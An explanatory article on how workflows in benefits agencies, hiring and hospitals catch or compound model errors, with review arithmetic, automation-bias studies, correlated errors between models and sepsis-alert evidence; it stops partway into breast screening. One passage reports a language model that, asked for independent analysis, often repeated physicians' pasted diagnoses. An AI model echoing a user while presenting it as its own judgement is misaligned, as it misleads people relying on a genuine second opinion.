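# How organizational workflows absorb or amplify model errors after deployment

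## What does it mean for a workflow to absorb or amplify an error?

Hospitals, employers and public agencies use software models to score, rank and sort the people they treat, hire or pay. These models sometimes make a *model error*, which is an output (a score, label, ranking, draft or recommendation) that is wrong for the case it concerns. An error causes harm, such as a missed diagnosis or a lost benefit, only when a person or another piece of software acts on it. The *workflow* is the sequence of people, software, rules and deadlines that turns the output into that action. Because workflows differ, two organizations can use the same model, with the same accuracy, and cause very different amounts of harm.

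### One wrong output, from screen to repair

Suppose a state agency uses a language model to check applications for food benefits. The model misreads a pay stub, and its output wrongly flags the household for underreporting its wages by $400 a month. At review, an experienced worker with forty more flags waiting finds the pay stub hard to read and confirms the flag. A caseworker then takes action by lowering the benefit. The household gets notice in the form of a smaller payment, perhaps with a letter that gives the reason. To appeal, someone in the household has to work out which figure is wrong, know that they can object, and do so before the deadline, after which the lower benefit stands. Repair, if it comes, means restoring the benefit and paying back the shortfall. A careful agency would also check whether the model misread the same employer's pay stubs in other files.

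Any of these stages could have stopped the error, and several could have made it worse. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that the safety of a deployed system depends on whether errors stay "visible, contestable, containable, and recoverable". Their essay is a perspective piece without data, but the four adjectives give a usable test. A workflow *absorbs* a model error when it corrects the output before anyone acts on it, or keeps the resulting harm small and undoes it quickly. It *amplifies* error when it adds mistakes the model did not make, or lets a wrong output reach more people, do more harm or last longer than it had to.

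The person harmed can bear much of the burden in the later stages. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Aiha Nguyen of the research institute Data & Society described a New York City chatbot that gave businesses wrong information about the laws they had to follow. The people at risk were employees and renters, not the businesses asking the questions. To protect themselves, employees and renters would have had to know which law someone was breaking and file a complaint.

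### Three settings

In medicine, *clinical decision support* is software that gives a health professional information or advice about a particular patient. Typical outputs listed in January 2026 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) include warnings about drug interactions, ranked lists of treatment options, reminders and estimates of risk. The professional decides what to do with them. US law exempts some of this software from regulation as a medical device if the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and does not rely primarily on the recommendation. The FDA does not consider software for urgent decisions to meet this condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time for the review.

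Hiring software typically gives each application a score, a rank or a pass-or-reject label, and a recruiter or hiring manager decides whom to interview. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) surveys workplace failures, including biased résumé screeners. For their own analysis, the researchers started with 1,256 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly on news reports, and classified 286 of them as incidents at work. Error rates can't be calculated from such a collection, especially for hiring, because applicants who never learn that they were ranked low can't report it.

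In benefits agencies, a model may check a human decision about who is eligible and for how much. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates this design for SNAP, the main US food-assistance program. A caseworker makes a preliminary decision. A statistical model then ranks cases by their risk of containing an error, or a language model flags specific discrepancies in the file, or both. An experienced reviewer examines the selected cases, and the caseworker corrects confirmed mistakes before the agency pays. The simulation assumes that the language model flags 80% of the errors it could in principle detect and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they check. Together, these rates mean that 64% of detectable errors are corrected if staff get through every flag, but Chohlas-Wood calls the technology's effectiveness at this task largely unproven.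 Other automated benefits systems apply fixed rules and contain no learned model, so their failures are evidence about workflows but not about model quality.

### False alarms, misses and automation bias

A *false positive* is a flag on a case that does not have the problem the system is meant to detect, such as a sepsis alert for a patient without sepsis or the misread pay stub above. A *false negative* is a failure to flag a case that does have the problem. Who is harmed depends on the setting. A missed sepsis case endangers the patient, whereas a missed overpayment costs the agency money and leaves the household better off for now. If a hiring screener is meant to flag qualified people, its false negatives are the qualified people it rejects.

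False alarms also get much more scrutiny than misses, because many workflows send only flagged cases to a reviewer. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, illustrate this with a thought experiment about software that detects 95% of lung nodules on chest X-rays. The department requires radiologists to write down their own assessment before they see a flagged finding, so that they don't simply agree with it. When the software misses a nodule, it returns "no findings" and this safeguard is never triggered. The radiologist looks less carefully, and the hospital records the miss as the radiologist's oversight without mentioning the software. Karraz and Shahin propose this as a hypothesis and have not measured how often it happens. If they are right, incident records understate software's role in missed diagnoses.

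*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. The FDA separates the resulting mistakes into errors of commission (following wrong advice) and errors of omission (failing to act because no prompt appeared), and warns that urgency makes the bias worse. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University policy center CSET, finds the bias more likely where an organization's goals and its policies for using a system do not match.

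### How many errors are left after review

Whether review helps is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let N be the number of cases and e the model error rate. The *catch rate* c is the share of wrong outputs that review corrects before action. The *wrongful override rate* f is the share of correct outputs that review changes to wrong ones. The errors left after review are then

N[e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f].

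The left-hand term counts wrong outputs that pass review, and the right-hand term counts correct outputs that reviewers wrongly override. With 10,000 cases and a wrongful override rate of 2%, the results are as follows.

| Model error rate | Catch rate | Errors from the model alone | Wrong outputs missed | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 500 | 200 | 190 | 390 |
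| 5% | 38% | 500 | 310 | 190 | 500 |
| 5% | 25% | 500 | 375 | 190 | 565 |
| 1% | 60% | 100 | 40 | 198 | 238 |
| 1% | 100% | 100 | 0 | 198 | 198 |

At a 5% model error rate, review lowers the number of errors only if reviewers catch more than 38% of the model's errors. If they catch less than that, the agency pays for reviewers and gets more errors than the model would have made alone. Such a low catch rate is plausible. The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes a mammogram experiment in which inexperienced radiologists rated only about 20% of images correctly when the software's suggestion was wrong.

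If the model's error rate is 1% and reviewers spoil 2% of correct outputs, review increases the number of errors whatever its catch rate. In 10,000 outputs, reviewers who found all 100 of the model's errors would still spoil 198 correct outputs. In general, review reduces the number of errors only when the catch rate c is greater than f(1 − e)/e, where e is the model's error rate and f is the share of correct outputs that reviewers spoil. This threshold rises quickly as the model improves. With f at 2%, it passes 100% once the model's error rate drops below about 1.96%.

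*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on review capacity, calculates undetected errors as volume times error probability times the chance of missing an error. This is the formula above with f set to zero, and under that assumption review can be useless but never harmful. Naito's version also makes clear that an organization observes only the errors its reviewers catch. In the example, reviewers who catch 60% of the model's errors report 300 of them, and reviewers who catch 25% report 125. A manager who judged the model by those reports would think it was better in the office where review is worse.

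The formula treats c and f as fixed, but they depend on workload, among other things. Naito's condition for real review is that the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewer time available. Suppose staff have half the hours they need for the 10,000 cases. If they review half the cases properly and pass the rest through, the catch rate falls to 30% and the wrongful override rate to 1%, leaving 445 errors. If they rush through all the cases, and the catch rate falls to 30% while the wrongful override rate stays at 2%, 540 errors remain, which is more than with no review. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of empirical studies, found that people, including experts, monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not fix this.

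The rates also depend on the model. At the National Academies workshop, David Bates of Harvard University worried that people will oversee AI less closely as its accuracy improves, and Naito likewise expects reviewers to miss a disproportionate share of rare errors. If an upgrade cuts the model error rate from 5% to 2.5%, but reviewers relax and their catch rate falls from 60% to 25%, about 383 errors remain after review, compared with 390 before the upgrade. Without reviewers, the new model would have made 250 errors.

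An overall catch rate can also hide differences between types of error. Suppose 300 of the 500 errors are false positives and 200 are false negatives, and only flagged cases go to review. Reviewers who correct 80% of the false positives catch 48% of all errors but none of the false negatives.

### Number of errors and error impact

The formula counts an hour's delay and a missed cancer as one error each. *Error impact* is the harm errors cause, given how many people they affect, how severe the harm is and how long it lasts. It can rise even when the number of errors falls. In a hypothetical example, one agency's review leaves 390 wrong benefit cuts, each lasting a year because the letters give no reason and appeals are slow. Another agency has no review and makes 500 wrong cuts, but it explains each one and corrects it within a month. The first agency has fewer errors but 4,680 household-months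 of wrongly reduced benefits, compared with at most 500 at the second. The first agency's review absorbed some errors, but its unexplained letters and slow appeals amplified the rest.

Official measures capture some of this. The SNAP payment error rate is the total of dollars overpaid and underpaid as a share of all benefits, so a large mistake counts for more than a small one. Auditors also ignore differences below a threshold, which was $56 in fiscal 2024. But the rate counts overpayments and underpayments equally, even though only an underpayment leaves a family short of food that month.

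Software differs from a tired caseworker mainly in how many files one fault can affect. A clerk who misreads a pay stub gets one file wrong, while a model that cannot read a certain employer's pay stubs may get every such file wrong, and a reviewer who sees the files one at a time is unlikely to notice the pattern. Staff also have to spend time later on *rework*, correcting errors that passed review. *Queue & AI* (2026), which models how AI changes the flow of work through an organization, treats review time, the errors left after review and the resulting rework as properties of the workflow. Benchmarks that score a model on isolated tasks do not measure these properties.

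### Compared with what?

No workflow gets every case right, including the one a model replaces. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) put the national SNAP payment error rate at 10.62% for fiscal 2025, or $10.1 billion in over- and underpayments. Bates cited a study in which one in four inpatients suffered harm. An agency or hospital that rejects a model because it makes mistakes keeps the mistakes it already has, so the useful comparison is between the whole workflow with the model and without it.

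*Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools* (Nord-Bronzyk, Savulescu et al., 2025) examines a score that predicts which emergency patients are likely to die. Nurses in Singapore already sort patients into four levels of urgency. The proposed system would suggest moving a patient up one level for a high score and down one for a low score, but the nurse could disagree. Both the existing scale and the new score can rank a patient too high, which takes staff away from others, or too low, which leaves a sick person waiting. In past records from Singapore General Hospital, with 42,676 patients in the test group, the score predicted death within 30 days better than the existing scale. This is a reason to take the score seriously, and Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues add that delaying its use has drawbacks in crowded emergency departments. But the result does not yet show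 that patients do better when nurses use the score. Outcomes after launch will not easily settle that question, because the treatment that follows a triage decision changes what happens to the patient, and some false positives can look like correct predictions.

Naito points out that comparing error rates can mislead when failures are severe, because the number of failures is what matters. An office that decided 1,000 cases a year by hand and got 10% wrong made 100 errors. If automation lets it decide 10,000 cases a year and get 5% wrong, it makes 500. Whether that is progress depends on whether the people in the other 9,000 cases previously waited, went to another office or never had their cases opened.

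## When do reviewers catch a wrong output, and when do they adopt it?

Reviewers can report only the errors they notice, so an organization cannot calculate from their reports what share of all errors they catch. To measure this, researchers give professionals deliberately wrong advice and count how often their final answer is still right.

### Planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard classification that helps doctors decide on the next step in a patient's care. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists thought an AI system had produced these suggestions, but the researchers had prepared them. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

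When the AI suggested the correct category, radiologists at every level of experience chose it about 80% of the time. When it suggested a wrong one, accuracy fell to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, 25% among moderately experienced ones and 46% among very experienced ones. Only five radiologists were in the very experienced group, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

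These percentages are a poor guide to what would happen in a clinic. The tool was simulated, so its errors may not resemble those of a working product. Radiologists would catch fewer errors if a real model failed mostly on ambiguous images, which they also find hard, and more if it failed mostly on images that no radiologist would misread. The readers also knew that no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

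The 30% error rate, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes as far above that of systems in clinical use, could bias the catch rate in either direction. Readers who see a wrong suggestion every third or fourth image may grow suspicious and catch more errors than they would if errors were rare. But the ten correct suggestions at the start may have led them to trust the tool too much. The high error rate certainly inflates the number of mistakes. If readers catch 20% of a model's errors across 10,000 mammograms, they miss 80 errors at a 1% error rate and 2,400 at a 30% rate. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can sway even experts, but it cannot be used to predict how many patients a real tool would harm.

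Dratsch's readers saw wrong suggestions, but a tool can also mislead readers by failing to flag a problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined the same 60 cases with and without software. On cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the software and 39% with it. This study is also small, and the researchers deliberately included many software errors.

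Experience seems to make reviewers less likely to adopt a wrong output, though the size of the effect varies. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans, some of which carried false AI findings. For the scans with false findings, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 unremarkable in both conditions. A scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, also found that experts and people with more self-confidence were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

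Doctors can also adopt errors from the fluent advice of language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial from 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations with errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

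That gap probably understates the effect of reading a wrong recommendation, because only about 70% of participants chose to consult the model, as NEJM Clinician reports, and the flawed-advice group also had three cases with sound advice. That group put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If both groups did equally well on the three sound cases, the flawed-advice group was right on about 62% of the flawed ones.

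The tendency to adopt wrong advice may not be specific to AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell to a similar extent in both cases. A hospital that replaces a colleague's second opinion with software may therefore keep a problem it already had.

### Low reliance and its cost

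Some professionals barely respond to AI advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists viewed 24 images of skin lesions. They rated each lesion on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant, saw the AI's rating, and could then change their own. The researchers told them the AI was 80% accurate and deliberately made it wrong on five of the 24 images.

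Dermatologists appeared to resist automation bias strongly, but they resisted the AI's correct advice even more than its wrong advice. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they kept the right answer 85.6% of the time. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer only 10% of the time. Their average accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 65%, while the AI's own accuracy was 79%.

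Resisting wrong advice is also different from catching it, because a reviewer who ignores the model catches only the errors they would have avoided on their own. The dermatologists' first answers were right in only about half of the cases with wrong advice, so they often had no correct answer to defend. In the published counts, their final answers were right in 490 of 1,115 cases with wrong advice (a 44% catch rate) and wrong in 1,251 of 4,237 cases with correct advice (a 30% wrongful override rate). The researchers scored answers near the middle of the scale as wrong, so some of these errors are expressions of doubt.

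*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a pilot study of 68 people, mostly nurses. Each saw 21 fictional cases with AI recommendations, 11 of which were wrong, and learned after every decision whether the recommendation had been correct. Participants rejected 16% of the correct recommendations and accepted 50% of the wrong ones, even though they reported trusting the wrong ones less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. A hospital therefore won't learn how many errors its staff catch by surveying them about trust.

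Review reduces errors when the model's error rate is above f/(c + f), which is the earlier condition rearranged. These rates let us calculate that threshold.

| Reviewers | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate | Model error rate above which review reduces errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced readers, Dratsch and colleagues | 20% | 20% | 51% |
| Very experienced readers, Dratsch and colleagues | 46% | 18% | 28% |
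| Dermatologists, Küper and colleagues | 44% | 30% | 40% |
| Mostly nurses, Choudhury and colleagues | 50% at most | 16% | about 25% |

The catch rate in the last row is a maximum because rejecting a wrong recommendation does not guarantee a right decision. If a model were wrong 5% of the time, all four groups would make more errors using it than it made alone. This alone does not justify removing reviewers from clinics, because both rates would change with a different model and a different mix of cases, and a BI-RADS rating that is one category off counts as an error here even if the patient's care would have been the same.

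Still, people worried about automation bias can forget that overriding an accurate tool also causes errors. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images, saw the AI's recommendation and then gave a final answer. In the 499 instances where their first diagnosis differed from the recommendation, their final diagnosis was correct 95.9% of the time when they accepted the recommendation and 31.7% of the time when they rejected it. Telling such clinicians to be more sceptical of every recommendation would probably make their patients worse off.

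### What the Allegheny call workers had

The physicians in these experiments had less information than they would have at work. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, which reports experiments on how physicians learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions, acknowledges that clinicians normally also know a patient's history, other illnesses and the course of the disease. A fault in a child-welfare system shows what reviewers can do when they have this kind of background information.

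In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical tool that displays a risk score from 1 to 20, which reflects the chance that the county will later remove a child from the home or receive another report. If the estimated risk of removal is high enough, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

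Some time after launch, the county discovered that faulty database queries had been returning zeros for some of the tool's inputs. Most displayed scores were close to the correct scores, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and checked whether workers had followed the wrong ones.

Workers often did not follow a wrong score. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score was too low, but only about 30% of the others. Scores that were too high misled them more. Workers investigated 66% of all reports with the mandatory label, and 57% of those that should not have had it. They were not ignoring the tool, since the investigation rate for reports that the correct score would have labeled mandatory rose from 58% before launch to 71% afterwards.

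Several features of the job could explain this. Workers heard the allegations themselves, and they could look up the family's records, which still contained the history that the tool was reading as zero. Unlike workers in some offices, they had time to do so. They had made these decisions for years without a score, and they had the authority to disagree with it, though they needed a supervisor's approval for the highest scores. The workflow also sent every call to a person, so workers still reviewed calls with scores that were too low, which they would not have seen in a system that shows reviewers only flagged cases.

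De-Arteaga and colleagues studied past decisions and could not vary these features one at a time, so nobody knows which mattered most. They also ask whether workers hired after the launch, who never learned to decide without the score, would do as well. A score counts as wrong here if it differs from what the model should have displayed, whether or not it was a wrong judgment about the child. But later events suggest that the workers' decisions were sensible. Of the reports they investigated in the 11-to-15 band, the county went on to provide services in more than half of those with understated scores and in 15% of the others.

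Workers may have judged these families correctly without noticing that the scores were wrong. They absorbed many individual errors, but the fault behind those errors stayed in the system until someone found it.

### Explanations, warnings and training

After the mammogram experiment, Thomas Dratsch suggested in the RSNA release that tools should display their confidence levels, that users should learn how the tools reach their results, and that readers should be made to feel accountable for their decisions. The evidence for explanations is not encouraging so far. The simulated tool in Dratsch's experiment displayed a heatmap, a colored overlay on the image, and readers still followed its wrong suggestions.

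Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested explanations from a real model with real errors. The model had done well on laboratory test images but was right on only 12 of the 21 hospital X-ray examinations in the study. The 94 participants, all radiographers or radiography students, first judged each image without AI feedback. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that influenced the model, and later its diagnosis with a percentage confidence. This feedback generally improved their accuracy, but it did not help when the model was wrong. It also did not help students with images that showed a fracture or other abnormality.

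One reason may be that a wrong finding comes with a heatmap too. The heatmap shows which part of the image influenced the model, but the reader still has to decide whether the model interpreted that part correctly. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that many explanations are approximations computed after the prediction. They can make an output more persuasive without helping anyone judge whether it is good.

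The Allegheny tool gave no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that displaying its inputs might have exposed the fault, or might have led workers to trust the display and stop opening the records. An explanation probably helps most when reviewers can check it against another source. For example, if the tool displayed "no previous reports" and the file contained four, a reviewer who compared them would easily notice the error.

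Every doctor in the Pakistani trial had completed 20 hours of training, including practice in evaluating AI output critically, but they were still prone to adopting its errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training reduced the problem.

A short warning may be worth trying first, since wording is easy to change. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants sorted images by whether dark or light cells were more common, with help from an AI that gave wrong advice on one type of image. Participants told nothing about the AI's accuracy misclassified 29% of those images. Those told it was "80% correct" misclassified 20%, and those told it was "20% wrong" misclassified 13%, although the two statements mean the same thing. The warning did not appear to affect performance when the advice was correct. Sorting these images is very different from diagnosing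 patients, so the results may not carry over to medical work.

### Who judges first

Another common proposal is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the output, as the radiologists did in the lung-nodule example. There is less research on this than its popularity suggests. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant*, which contrasts reasoning before and after consulting AI for medical trainees, describes the supposed effects on reasoning as conceptual rather than established.

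People who commit to an answer before seeing advice can still differ in how much they rely on it. Küper's dermatologists committed first and then hardly changed their answers. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 50 physicians answer four questions about a patient with chest pain, gave them advice from GPT-4 after each answer and let them revise. The physicians' accuracy rose by about 18 percentage points. Part of the reason they revised more may be that they could read an argument, while the dermatologists saw only a number on a scale. Goh's team planted no errors in the advice, so the study shows that physicians will change their minds after committing, but not whether they do so only when they should.

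In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 physicians to see a language model's opinion either before or after forming their own. Average scores on the diagnostic cases were 85% with the AI first and 82% with the AI second, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient, physicians who saw the AI first scored about nine points higher. However, the model was good at these cases and the researchers planted no errors, so following it closely was usually right. Following a worse model just as closely could lower scores.

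The trial also found that physicians' answers could influence the model's. In the AI-second group, physicians pasted their own answers into the chat along with the case. The model was instructed to analyze the case independently before considering those answers, but in 48% of a sample of these cases, the list it gave as its independent analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses. When the model went first, only 3% of its lists included all three diagnoses that the physicians had reached on their own. The model was therefore often repeating the physicians' diagnoses when they thought they were getting a second opinion. A safer design would send the model the case without the physician's answer and combine the two answers only after both are recorded.

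Recording a reviewer's judgment before they see the model's advice makes automation bias measurable, even if it does not reduce it. Küper and colleagues could count the right answers that became wrong after wrong advice only because they had both the first answer and the final one. A hospital would also need to keep both answers to count these cases.

### When a second check adds little

Many organizations try to catch errors by adding a second check, such as another reviewer or model. How much this helps depends on whether the two checks fail on the same cases. The chance that both are wrong equals the chance that the first is wrong times the chance that the second is wrong when the first is.

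Suppose two checks each get 10% of 10,000 cases wrong. If their errors are independent, the second check fails on 10% of the first one's 1,000 errors, and 100 errors get past both. Now suppose that 1,000 of the cases are hard. Each check gets 55% of the hard cases wrong and 5% of the 9,000 easy ones. Each still makes 1,000 errors in total, so on its own it looks exactly as accurate as before. But even if chance alone decides which hard cases each one gets wrong, the number that both get wrong is now

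1,000 × 0.55² + 9,000 × 0.05² ≈ 325.

More than three times as many errors get through. These are *correlated errors*, which two checks tend to make on the same cases.

Automation bias is one reason reviewers' errors correlate with the model's. A radiologist working alone might misread different images than the model does, but a radiologist who adopts the model's suggestion also adopts its errors. The Allegheny workers were a useful check partly because they had the phone call and the original records, which did not pass through the faulty queries.

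Using a different language model as the second check avoids automation bias, but the two models may still share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. On another with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

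This is a problem for a workflow that accepts an answer when two models agree and sends only disagreements to a person. Suppose each of the 325 shared errors in the example above is on a question with three wrong options. If the models picked among those options at random, they would agree on about 108 wrong answers, which the workflow would accept. At Kim's 60% agreement rate, it would accept 195. That rate applies only to questions both models get wrong, so it does not measure how often a second model fails when the first one does.

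A second model may repeat the first one's errors even if it comes from another company. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors, but also that the more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even when their companies and designs differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. If the pattern has held since 2025, the wrong answers of today's more accurate models match even more often. The researchers also found correlated errors when models rated résumés, and such errors could shut the same applicant out of many jobs.

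Shared errors also distort quality measurements that use a model as the judge. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake, so it overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. It also marks correct answers from better models as wrong when its own answer would be wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of model and judge on cases with known answers. Before relying on one model to check another, an organization could similarly count how many of the checked model's known errors the checker catches.

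An agency worried about misread pay stubs could also check the model's figure against different evidence, such as the employer's payroll records. That would probably help more than having a second model read the same blurry scan.

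## What happens to errors when hospitals put models into live care?

In an experiment with planted errors, a reviewer has one output to judge and little else to do. Clinicians on a hospital ward must also attend to other patients and alarms, and a colleague may step in before a wrong output does harm. Studies of live care capture these conditions, but they are harder to interpret because clinicians often choose when to use the model, and it can take years to learn which outputs were wrong.

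### Sepsis alerts and alert fatigue

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Prompt treatment can save lives, so many hospitals run software that scans patient records and alerts staff when the risk looks high. Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it, so random scoring would get 0.5. The model detected 33% of the sepsis cases and raised false alarms in 17% of the other stays, according to *Systems Bioengineering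 of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review. These rates imply that it flagged about 18% of all stays, and that staff had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers attributed the disagreement to definitions. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise to be useful to patients or hospitals. Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside tests.

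Some of the model's correct alerts probably came too late to help. Antibiotic orders were among its inputs, so its score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that the model identified high-risk patients 87% of the time overall, but only 53% of the time using data recorded before staff ordered a blood culture.

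According to the same commentary, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. *Alert fatigue* is the tendency to stop responding to alerts when there are many and most are false. It leads to missed cases because staff who ignore false alerts also ignore some true ones. Suppose a model detects 33% of sepsis cases and staff respond to 13% of its alerts, true and false alike. Its alerts would then prompt a response in only about 4% of sepsis cases. The real figure could be higher, since a nurse may check on a patient without acknowledging the alert in the software.

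### Quick responses and lower mortality

Staff responded far more often to the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which Johns Hopkins developed with nurses and intensive-care doctors. After feedback from clinicians, its developers made it wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting. Over two years at five hospitals, staff evaluated 89% of its 31,591 alerts, and 73% within three hours, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. TREWS detected 82% of sepsis cases, and clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

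A 2022 study examined 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (a relative reduction of 18.7%) among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours.

This does not prove that the alert saved lives. The study compared fast responses to TREWS alerts with slow ones and had no group without alerts. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that patients who waited longer may have had a smaller or overwhelmed care team, which could have harmed them with or without the software. The patients may also have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. A clinician who sees obvious signs of sepsis will confirm the alert quickly, but would probably have treated that patient quickly anyway.

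A hospital could test the effect of alerts by randomizing which patients or wards get them. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, describes a trial in Thailand that did something similar. About 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care. This is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, but not that it helps more patients survive. Only three of the 11 studies in the review measured what happened after hospitals put an alert into use.

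### What changed with a better sepsis model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. It did better than the first version at all four, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. But when the researchers set the alert threshold to detect 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

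Many alerts are false partly because sepsis is rare. At Michigan, the published rates imply that 1,000 encounters would produce about 25 true alerts and 163 false ones. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the model falsely flagged 4% of patients without sepsis, compared with 17% at Michigan. But only 1.8% of the patients analyzed at MetroHealth had sepsis, so 1,000 encounters would still produce about 39 false alerts and 11 true ones.

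These figures count each patient once, but the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes. If every score above the threshold triggered an alert, staff would handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number, but most of the remaining alerts are false.

The model also misses more patients than its 60% detection rate suggests. It gives no reliable score in the first hour of care without a blood count, and Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that window. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as misses, the model detected about 42% of cases there. The study also counted patients as septic only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so it leaves out patients whom both the model and the staff missed.

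A hospital can reduce the burden of false alarms by changing who receives them. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) describes Sepsis Watch, a system in which a rapid-response nurse reviews the model's output and decides whether to involve the treating team. It also describes a program in five emergency departments that combined automated monitoring with nurse navigators and remote specialists. In that program, the share of patients who received the full set of recommended sepsis treatments rose from 68.4% to 78.3%. The evidence for both programs is observational, and the second changed staffing along with software, so the model may account for only part of the improvement.

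### One reader or two in breast screening

Many European breast screening programs guard against individual mistakes by having two radiologists read every mammogram. If either is suspicious, a *consensus meeting* decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. AI can replace some of this checking or add to it, and that choice determines what happens when the model is wrong.

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested AI as a replacement for some second readings by radiologists. It randomly assigned women in Sweden's public screening program to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. The software also gave the radiologists decision support.

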